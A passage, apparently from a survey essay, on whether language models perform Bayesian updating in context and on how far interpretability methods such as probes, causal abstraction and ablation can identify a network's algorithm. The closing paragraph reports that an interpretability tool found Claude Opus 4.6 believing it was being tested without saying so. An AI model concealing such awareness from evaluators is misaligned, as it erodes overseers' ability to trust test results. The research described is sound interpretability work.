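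People's estimates in such tasks lean towards the middle of the range, as a Bayesian's would if its measurements were noisy, and so did some of the models' estimates. This alone is weak evidence of Bayesian reasoning because, as in the human timing experiments, an observer with no prior could produce the same pattern from a learned line or curve. Ma and colleagues also fitted a Kalman filter, a Bayesian model that updates its expectation after every trial. Once the filter settles, its expectation moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new stimulus, like that of the fixed-step error corrector in the coin example.

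A good fit under fixed conditions wasn't enough, so the researchers devised a Bayesian Consistency Score based on five changes that should make an observer rely more on its prior. In two they blurred the images, in one they lengthened the history of earlier trials, in another they stated the range of recent values, and in another they warned the model of noise and told it to "behave like a Bayesian observer". For each change, a model gains a point if the fitted weight on its prior rises or stays the same, and loses one if the weight falls. It scores zero if it almost ignores the stimulus. Over three tasks, the total can range from −15 to 15.

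GPT-5 Mini's scores add up to about 12 and Llama-4 Maverick's to about 11. A model whose weights moved up or down at random would total 11 or more in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts, so these two models clearly adapted in the right direction. Five of the other seven totals are below 6, where chance is a more plausible explanation. The score also ignores the size of each change, so it can't distinguish a Bayesian from an observer that gives cautious answers when a picture looks blurry. A model that relies more on its prior after being told to act like a Bayesian may just be following the instruction.

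The cue-combination results were less flattering to GPT-5 Mini. On the path task, its error was 1% of that of an observer that always gives the middle of the range when it received text, and 20% when it received an image. If the two errors are unbiased and independent, the optimal weight on the image is

0.01² / (0.01² + 0.20²) = 0.0025

The image should therefore have had almost no influence when the model also received the text, but it still affected the answers. So the model with the highest consistency total was poor at combining cues. Llama-4 Maverick did better than the best weighted average of its text-only and image-only answers, which suggests it combined the sources nonlinearly. Ma and colleagues describe their analysis as behavioural and leave the mechanism to later work.

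### How much of the past do models use?

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave small open models lists of coin tosses and read the probability of heads on the next toss directly from the output. With no tosses in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias had little effect on models without instruction training, which mostly kept the probability of heads between 60% and 80%. Giving example tosses worked better. Three tosses improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 did not make them fully match the true bias.

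The researchers then changed the coin's bias from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through 100 tosses. Ordinary Bayesian counting did not explain the models' predictions, so the researchers added a discount, γ, that shrinks the old counts before each new toss:

new count of heads = γ × old count + 1 if the toss is heads

The count of tails works the same way, and the prediction is the share of heads in the total. Ordinary counting has a γ of 1, whereas the best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. The total count levels off at 1/(1 − γ), which is about eight tosses for Llama-3.1-8B (γ = 0.88) but only 1.4 for the model with the lowest γ. After each toss, that model's prediction moves 69% of the way towards the outcome.

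Gupta and colleagues attribute most departures from Bayesian behaviour to poor priors rather than faulty updating. This is hard to reconcile with the lowest discount factors, because an observer who believes a coin has a fixed bias should never forget a toss. Forgetting makes sense if the observer expects the bias to change, as it did here. But once the total discounted count levels off, discounted counting is identical to error correction with a fixed step, so the fit doesn't favour a Bayesian algorithm over a simpler one. Gupta and colleagues say they do not claim the models are Bayesian internally.

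### The martingale test

A Bayesian model may fit badly only because the researcher chose the wrong prior. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a property that holds for every prior, as long as the order of the observations doesn't matter.

An exact Bayesian can't expect to change its prediction by imagining more data. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the coin observer gives heads a probability of 0.667. Suppose it makes up an eleventh toss by drawing from this prediction. Two times in three the imagined toss is heads, and the prediction rises to 0.692. One time in three it is tails, and the prediction falls to 0.615. The average is still 0.667. In general,

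p(next observation | data) = average of p(later observation | data and imagined observations in between)

A predictor has the martingale property if its prediction for a later observation stays the same, on average, after it sees observations sampled from its own predictions. This property follows from exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the same observations is equally probable. De Finetti's theorem shows that, under mild conditions, any exchangeable predictor is Bayesian for some prior. A clear violation of the martingale property therefore rules out every exact Bayesian observer that treats the observations as exchangeable, whatever its prior.

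Passing the test proves much less, as three ways of predicting coin tosses illustrate.

| Rule | Ignores the order of past tosses | Has the martingale property |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary counting, (h + 1)/(n + 2) | Yes | Yes |
| Discounted counting, with γ below 1 | No | Yes |
| Probability of 0.9 for whichever side is ahead, 0.5 for a tie | Yes | No |

Discounted counting passes, even though its prediction depends on order, because an imagined toss leaves that prediction unchanged on average. The last rule ignores order but fails. After 6 heads and 5 tails it gives heads 0.9, but an imagined tail would produce a tie, so its average prediction after one imagined toss is 0.86. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes more generally that a network built to ignore the order of its context can still lack the martingale property.

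Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4. They gave each model 50 tosses, let it generate more, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model. Most models stayed within the expected range over 25 generated tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent over 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. A separate check found that the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as observations accumulated. This check should also catch discounted counting, because an observer that keeps forgetting earlier observations never becomes certain.

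Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They also explained why long continuations are an especially severe test. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong at least once in 22% of continuations of 25 tosses and 63% of continuations of 100. Such a model could still predict the next real toss well.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models are not exact Bayesian predictors but ask how much the violations worsen predictions. Suppose the correct probability of heads is 0.667, and a model gives 0.60 for one order of the tosses and 0.74 for another. An exact Bayesian who ignores order would give the same probability both times. The model's average extra penalty is only 0.016 bits per prediction, and nearly all of it would disappear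 if the model averaged its two answers. With 256 observations in the prompt, the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights lost 0.020 and 0.011 bits on two-way outcomes, and about twice as much on four-way ones. These figures include a small adjustment that keeps any probability from reaching zero.

Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a predictor that repeats the observed frequencies. The models were closer to the Bayesian answer, most clearly when there were few examples. This baseline is weak because it gives zero probability to any outcome that hasn't appeared yet. Adding one to every count fixes that, but the resulting predictor is exactly the ideal observer for a uniform prior. Chlon and colleagues treat it as another non-Bayesian baseline, but comparing a model with it can't show which kind of algorithm the model uses.

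### Priors and probabilities that models state

A model that repeats the frequencies it is shown can appear to have a prior. One way to recover a model's prior is to show it the result of 10 tosses, ask how many heads to expect in 100, simulate 10 new tosses with that proportion as the chance of heads, and repeat. If the model draws its answers from a posterior, they eventually follow its prior. Zhu and Griffiths used this method and found what looked like a strong belief that coins always land on the same side.

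Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a model with no such belief could produce the same result. If the model just repeats the observed frequency, answering 70 after seeing 7 heads in 10, the proportion drifts at random until a simulated set is all heads or all tails, and then stays there. Under this rule, a run that starts with 3 heads in 10 should end in all heads 30% of the time, whereas if the model uses a true prior, the final distribution should not depend on the start. GPT-4o mini followed the frequency rule. Two Claude models and Llama-3.1-70B ended with the same distribution from every start, and it was not concentrated at the extremes for any of them. GPT-4o always ended near all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, so agreement across starting points doesn't guarantee that the method has found a prior.

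Asking models directly for their probabilities also has problems. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two hospital workers was the doctor, before and after learning that one had performed surgery. The models' stated posteriors nearly matched those that Bayes' rule gives from their own stated priors and likelihoods. But in at least 99% of trials the models said that nurses never perform surgery, which makes the surgeon the doctor whatever the prior. Claude's stated posterior also varied with the order of the questions. It was 100% in every session that began with the likelihood questions, and typically 95% when those questions came last.

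More recent models do much better when they can work through the problem. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models' probabilities were consistent with one another and whether they matched exact posteriors. For example, it is inconsistent to give one outcome a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.5, because anyone who bets at those odds will pay 1.10 for two tickets that together return exactly 1. One test used invented protein classes and experiments so that models couldn't rely on remembered facts. Models without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the externally determined posteriors exactly, stayed consistent over more than ten observations, and with code could closely approximate posteriors that have no exact formula.

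A model that writes and runs a program for Bayes' rule satisfies the explicit-Bayes hypothesis in an obvious sense, because anyone can read the rule in the program. The program doesn't show whether the network applies the rule when it answers immediately. Written reasoning doesn't guarantee good updating either. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes comparing a model's immediate stated belief with the one it states after reasoning or seeing evidence. If the initial belief predicts the direction of the change, the model is departing from Bayesian updating, for example by growing more confident of whatever it already favoured.

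### Recommending flights

To find out whether a network uses beliefs when it answers immediately, researchers have to look inside it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues did this in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (2026), using a task and models from Qiu and colleagues. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's preferences stay fixed, so the assistant can infer them from earlier choices.

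Each preference is a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on one feature. A flight's utility is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by its weight. Qiu and colleagues' Bayesian assistant keeps a probability distribution over the weights, updates it after every round, and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility.

For a simplified example, suppose a user has chosen a flight that was both cheap and direct. The assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the user cares only about price and a 40% chance that they care only about stops. The next choice is between a cheap flight with two stops and an expensive direct one. If the scales run from 0 to 1 and the relevant weight is −1, the expected utilities are

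cheap flight with stops: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4

expensive direct flight: 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.6

The Bayesian assistant recommends the cheap flight, but a user who cares only about stops will choose the direct one. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on the assistant's recommendations (the Bayes-tuned copy) and another on the users' actual choices (the answer-tuned copy). Here the Bayes-tuned copy would learn to answer "cheap" and the answer-tuned copy "direct", although nothing in the conversation so far favours the direct flight.

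Training on actual choices also has a Bayesian optimum, the posterior predictive probability that the user will choose each flight. The most probable choice doesn't necessarily have the highest expected utility, but the bigger difference in practice may be that the assistant's recommendations are less noisy training data than the user's choices. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested both copies and the original model against four requirements, mainly using Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google.

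### Acting like a Bayesian and representing beliefs

In the last round, the Bayes-tuned model agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the answer-tuned model 69%, while the original model was near the chance level of 33%. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either tuned model, whereas order mattered in the coin and hospital experiments. Replacing three of the user's choices with random ones lowered agreement, as the researchers expected. The comparison favours the Bayes-tuned model because it was trained to imitate the same assistant it was compared with. But the Bayes-tuned model also predicted the users' actual choices better than the answer-tuned model did, except in some tests with random choices.

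When the Bayes-tuned model disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the answer-tuned model. The Bayes-tuned model's uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the assistant's (0.61, compared with 0.30 for the answer-tuned model). However, both tuned models were overconfident. They gave their preferred flight an average probability of more than 70%, while the assistant gave its own preferred flight 46%.

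Second, the model must represent the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes to read the assistant's prior and posterior for the last round from the model's activations. In both tuned models, the beliefs became readable from about layers 15 to 25 of 42. At the best layer, the probes' Kullback–Leibler divergence from the assistant's prior was 0.25 for the Bayes-tuned model and 0.40 for the answer-tuned one. A uniform guess would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature, and probes on the original model did little better. The original model receives the same conversations, so information in the input can't by itself explain the probes' success on the tuned models.

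The researchers used a rougher substitute for the likelihood. They tested whether the change in activations between two rounds predicted the change in the assistant's beliefs, and found correlations of 0.59 and 0.53. This shows that the activations carry information about how far the evidence should move a belief, but not that the models contain a separate likelihood to multiply by the prior.

The researchers judged that both tuned models met these two requirements, though the Bayes-tuned model met them more fully. From these results alone, they might have concluded that the models worked the same way and differed only in accuracy.

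### Changing a belief

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether a model acts on its beliefs by replacing them. For the belief "prefers long flights", for example, they averaged the model's activations over the 500 training conversations in which the assistant held that belief most strongly. They then mixed equal parts of this average and the activations for a new conversation. The change covered eight consecutive layers and 33 positions, starting where the model learns the user's fourth choice.

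The researchers made the corresponding change in the Bayesian assistant, which changed its recommendation in about a third of conversations. A model that used the injected belief should switch to the assistant's new recommendation in those conversations and keep its original answer in the rest. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for the two groups of conversations, so a model that never changes its answer scores 0.50. The Bayes-tuned model scored 0.77 and the answer-tuned model 0.52. Injecting random vectors of the same size barely changed the Bayes-tuned model's answers, so the disturbance alone can't explain its score.

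The answer-tuned model acts somewhat like a Bayesian and contains beliefs that probes can read, but replacing those beliefs has almost no effect on what it recommends. This is the study's most important result, and it was not apparent from the model's behaviour or the probes.

In the Bayes-tuned model, injection worked best around layers 15 to 22 and had no effect in the upper layers, where probes could still read the beliefs clearly. A likely explanation is that the model has already used the beliefs to form its recommendation by then, and nothing later uses the copy that remains. Someone who probed only the upper layers would have found accurate beliefs that no longer affected the recommendation.

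The method may partly explain the answer-tuned model's failure, because the researchers chose the layers, positions and strength of the injection to suit the Bayes-tuned model. When they injected each model's beliefs into the other, the answer-tuned model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61 and the Bayes-tuned model's score fell from 0.77 to 0.61. The rise shows that the answer-tuned model's recommendations can respond to beliefs to some extent.

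### From beliefs to a recommendation

If the two models differed only in the quality of their beliefs, the transplant should have brought the answer-tuned model up to 0.77. Tsvilodub and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that the models also differ in how they turn beliefs into recommendations, which the fourth requirement covers. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have led the two models to encode beliefs slightly differently, so that each decodes the other's imperfectly.

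A separate test avoids this problem. The researchers put the beliefs that the probes decoded from each model into the assistant's formula for expected utility. If the formula does much better than the model, the model is not making full use of the information it encodes.

| | Bayes-tuned model | Answer-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Divergence of decoded prior from the assistant's (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
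| Balanced accuracy after injecting its own beliefs | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when the formula uses its decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The formula improved on the Bayes-tuned model by only 0.02 but on the answer-tuned model by 0.09. The Bayes-tuned model therefore uses its decoded beliefs nearly as well as the ideal rule would, and most of its remaining errors probably come from the beliefs themselves. Tsvilodub and colleagues judge that the Bayes-tuned model partly meets the third and fourth requirements and that the answer-tuned model meets neither.

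The test still doesn't show that the Bayes-tuned model works with probabilities. Expected utility depends only on the average weight for each feature. In the simplified example, the averages of −0.6 for price and −0.4 for stops give the same utilities as the full calculation. A model could therefore make the right recommendation from four running scores, one for each feature. To update correctly, the model would need more than the averages, because they don't distinguish a user who cares about only one of the two features from one who cares moderately about both. But the injections replaced beliefs with strong ones about a single feature, so they didn't test whether the model uses the uncertainty around the averages.

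### One update at a time, or all at once?

An observer can apply Bayes' rule to the five rounds in two equivalent ways. It can update its belief after each round and keep only the result, or it can keep all the evidence and multiply the likelihoods together when it needs an answer.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to identify which method the Bayes-tuned model uses by blocking some of its attention. One mask let each recommendation use only the most recent feedback, as step-by-step updating requires, and reduced agreement with the assistant from 0.84 to 0.56. The other mask let the final recommendation use all the earlier flights and choices but blocked the connections needed for intermediate updates, and agreement fell to 0.68. Blocking the same number of positions at random reduced agreement to between 0.28 and 0.38.

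The model therefore seems closer to the all-at-once method, which suits a transformer because earlier positions remain available. However, both masks hurt performance considerably, perhaps partly because the model had never trained with either, so the result is only weak evidence about which algorithm the model runs.

### How far do the findings extend?

Tsvilodub and colleagues repeated their experiments on tuned versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B and found similar behavioural and probing results but different causal results. Injecting beliefs had a smaller effect on the Bayes-tuned Llama and almost none on the Bayes-tuned Qwen. The expected-utility formula improved the Bayes-tuned Qwen by 0.07 and the answer-tuned Qwen by 0.06, so the two Qwen models did not differ in how well they used their beliefs the way the two Gemma models did. The same training signal can evidently produce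 similar behaviour in different models without making their beliefs equally usable.

Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single, highly structured task in which the preferences for different features are independent. Their linear probes may have missed information stored in a more complicated form, and their injections replaced only the prior. They tested the step from beliefs to recommendations without tracing the computation of expected utility through the network. How the model forms its beliefs also remains open.

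The Bayesian assistant was useful even though no model fully matched it. It predicted which conversations would be hard, provided a standard for judging the decoded beliefs, and let researchers distinguish bad beliefs from poor use of good ones. Ku and colleagues give an older example in which a Bayesian analysis was useful without any claim about beliefs inside the network. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is common text, even in tasks where probability should not matter. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29, a number that appears less often in writing.

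## Can interpretability methods identify an algorithm uniquely?

Examining a network's internals can rule out some algorithms that match its behaviour, but several may still remain. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigates how many remain, using trained networks small enough to search for every circuit. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

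Researchers often look for a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in this network with everything else removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND, which gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. They counted an interpretation as consistent if each neuron's activation always fell in the range assigned to the value its gate should have. The circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations each on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

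### Matching an algorithm to a network

Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for where the network might run it. They usually use causal abstraction as their standard, and Geiger and colleagues base their criterion for implementing an algorithm on it. Causal abstraction requires a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, such that intervening on the states and intervening on the corresponding variables have matching effects.

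There are several ways to compute XOR in two steps. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether at most one input is 1, then answers 1 if both are true. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answers 1 if either is true. The two always give the same answers, but an interchange intervention can distinguish them. The intervention runs the algorithm on one input while replacing an intermediate result with its value from another input.

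| Algorithm's two checks | Results for inputs 0, 0 | Results for inputs 1, 1 | Results for 0, 0 with the first check taken from 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one; at most one | 0 and 1, answer 0 | 1 and 0, answer 0 | 1 and 1, answer 1 |
| Only the first; only the second | 0 and 0, answer 0 | 0 and 0, answer 0 | 0 and 0, answer 0 |

A researcher who thinks a certain neuron holds the "at least one" result can copy its activation from a run on 1, 1 into a run on 0, 0. If the network's answer changes to 1, the first algorithm has passed a test that ordinary inputs can't provide. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

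One group of neurons may match one algorithm while another group matches a different one. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on their XOR network and found perfect matches for both. They counted 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, even after excluding any contained in a larger one.

Some of these explanations agree about the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but the location may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a network applies Bayes' rule. It matters much more that two different algorithms passed the same test.

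XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

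They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search completely, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed. This suggests that the problem persists with more realistic data, though it is weak evidence about how many explanations would pass in a language model.

### When the map does the work

The mappings in the XOR network assigned variables to particular neurons. Larger networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers train a function to find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this function can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof covers interventions that use values from runs on real inputs, and it makes five assumptions:

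- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Every layer preserves the input completely, so that no two inputs lead to the same internal state.
- In every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The XOR example shows roughly why this works. Suppose a layer has a different state for each of the four inputs. The map can translate the state for 0, 0 into a value of 0 for "at least one" and 1 for "at most one", even if the network never computes these results. If a researcher then changes "at least one" to 1, the map must convert the new pair of results back into activations, and it can use any activations that make the network output 1. The intervention then has exactly the predicted effect because the map itself has carried out the algorithm's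 last step.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model must name the recipient. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. With a flexible nonlinear map, this algorithm perfectly matched even models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model they tested, with 410 million weights, started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map achieved near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training.

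Linear maps gave a more believable result, because their accuracy rose and fell with the model's own performance. Requiring the map to be linear restores much of what causal abstraction can tell us about a network, but it assumes that the network stores the relevant variables as directions in activation space, and some networks store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear storage. For other cases, they say they have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

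Testing the map on unfamiliar inputs also helps. The flexible map worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the training and test sentences used different names, so an ordinary test on held-out data would not have exposed the problem. For a network that tracks a coin's bias, a comparable test might be to train the map on short sequences and check it on longer ones.

The theorem doesn't apply to a network that discards information about its input, as the coin counter discards the order of the tosses, because no map can recover what the network has lost. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights almost never discard such information. Researchers can also avoid learned maps. In the Markov-chain experiments, Gibson and colleagues patched the whole output of an attention layer, so no map could have produced the effect.

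### Controls for probes

Researchers had already faced the same trade-off with probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by recognizing individual words and memorizing their labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

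| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identified parts of speech equally well, but the large nonlinear one could learn almost anything about a word. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer made individual words easier to recognize.

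Later work questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need baselines, but pointed out that the control gives a word such as "love" one label, even though it can be a noun or a verb. A probe then does best purely by memorizing, so the control is a poor comparison for a real linguistic task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

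Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the average margin was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

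Probes for beliefs can also mislead. An observer's uncertainty about a coin's bias shrinks as tosses accumulate, so a probe for that uncertainty could succeed by reading only the length of the sequence. If so, it would do about as well after the labels were shuffled among sequences of equal length. This kind of control can't show that the network uses what the probe finds. For example, the answer-tuned model that recommended flights contained beliefs that a probe could read but that had almost no effect on its recommendations.

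### A chip that engineers already understood

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a system whose workings are fully known. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers, as it started up three video games. They could record every transistor and disable any of them.

Disabling transistors one at a time had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. The other 385 transistors were necessary for only one or two of the games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of addition, that the other games happened not to use during start-up, but a researcher might conclude that some of them were specialized for Donkey Kong. Ablating parts of a neural network can mislead researchers in the same way.

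Recording the transistors' activity was no more informative. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they weren't directly involved in setting it. A statistical summary of all the transistors recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but finding these signals doesn't explain how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction. Jonas and Kording concluded that more data alone would not produce that explanation.

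Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running games, which each use many operations at once. Researchers who train a small network on one task have this advantage. Jonas and Kording also thought that the right hypothesis about the chip's structure would be fairly easy to test but hard to come up with. An ideal observer analysis can help by suggesting specific quantities to look for, such as a prior or a count of heads.

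Interpretability researchers have since added the opposite check, which is to apply a method to a system where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper lists similar failures in AI research, in which probes, circuit searches and causal abstraction all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The untrained LSTMs whose states translated into Bayesian ones are another example.

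The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomized versions of the network. If an effect is larger in the trained network than in all of 20 randomized ones, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 21, just under the usual 5% threshold. Some versions of the test take little compute even for large models, because researchers can randomize one block or rotate the activations in one layer without retraining. Passing the test shows that the explanation depends on something the network learned, but it doesn't help researchers choose between two algorithms that both fit the trained network and fail on the randomized ones.

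### How much uniqueness do researchers need?

A researcher can read and change every activation in a network, repeat a run exactly and try as many interventions as time allows, whereas neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons and can't rerun it from the same starting state. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that when some explanation fits the evidence perfectly, adding more kinds of intervention can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly but can't enlarge it. The interventions still have to be well chosen, because disabling one pathway may not change the network's output if another takes over.

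Each candidate algorithm also implies results for interventions that nobody has tried yet, including interventions on the parts of the network it leaves out. For example, if three particular neurons compute XOR, then holding those three fixed and changing the others should leave the output unchanged. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to account for excluded parts in this way. They did not apply this requirement when they counted explanations, so many of the ones they found might fail such a test.

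Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in the XOR experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

A researcher may not need a unique explanation. The counter and the error corrector always make the same guess about a coin, so someone who only wants to predict the network's next guess doesn't have to know which one it runs. The difference does matter to someone who plans to edit the stored number of tosses, because the two algorithms respond differently to that change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, so that readers can see whether the differences matter for their purpose. The paper also notes that identifying the one true algorithm still requires evidence that singles it out.

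### Large language models

Researchers can't enumerate the circuits of a large language model, and some leading teams have stopped treating a full account of its workings as their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact, but Lindsey writes that it now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what the model is doing.

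Reading an algorithm from a network's weights is hard even in very small models. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a transformer with a single layer. The network represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so features must share dimensions, and large weights can connect two features that are never active together. Someone reading the weights like a computer program would mistake this side effect of sharing for a step in the algorithm.

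Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic, arguing as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of weights. In an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, at least 99% of them were easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports the hypothesis with evidence that short descriptions of neurons in language models accurately predict when they will be active.

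If neurons are the natural units of a network, researchers have a reason to match algorithms to neurons directly. Doing so would rule out the overly powerful maps that Sutter and colleagues warn about, but it would not guarantee a unique algorithm. Méloux and colleagues interpreted their circuits one neuron at a time and still found hundreds of consistent interpretations for each circuit.

Other tools try to describe what a model's internal state contains instead of tracing an algorithm. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method before releasing its model Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested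 but did not say so. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description could help the second copy without accurately describing the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt.
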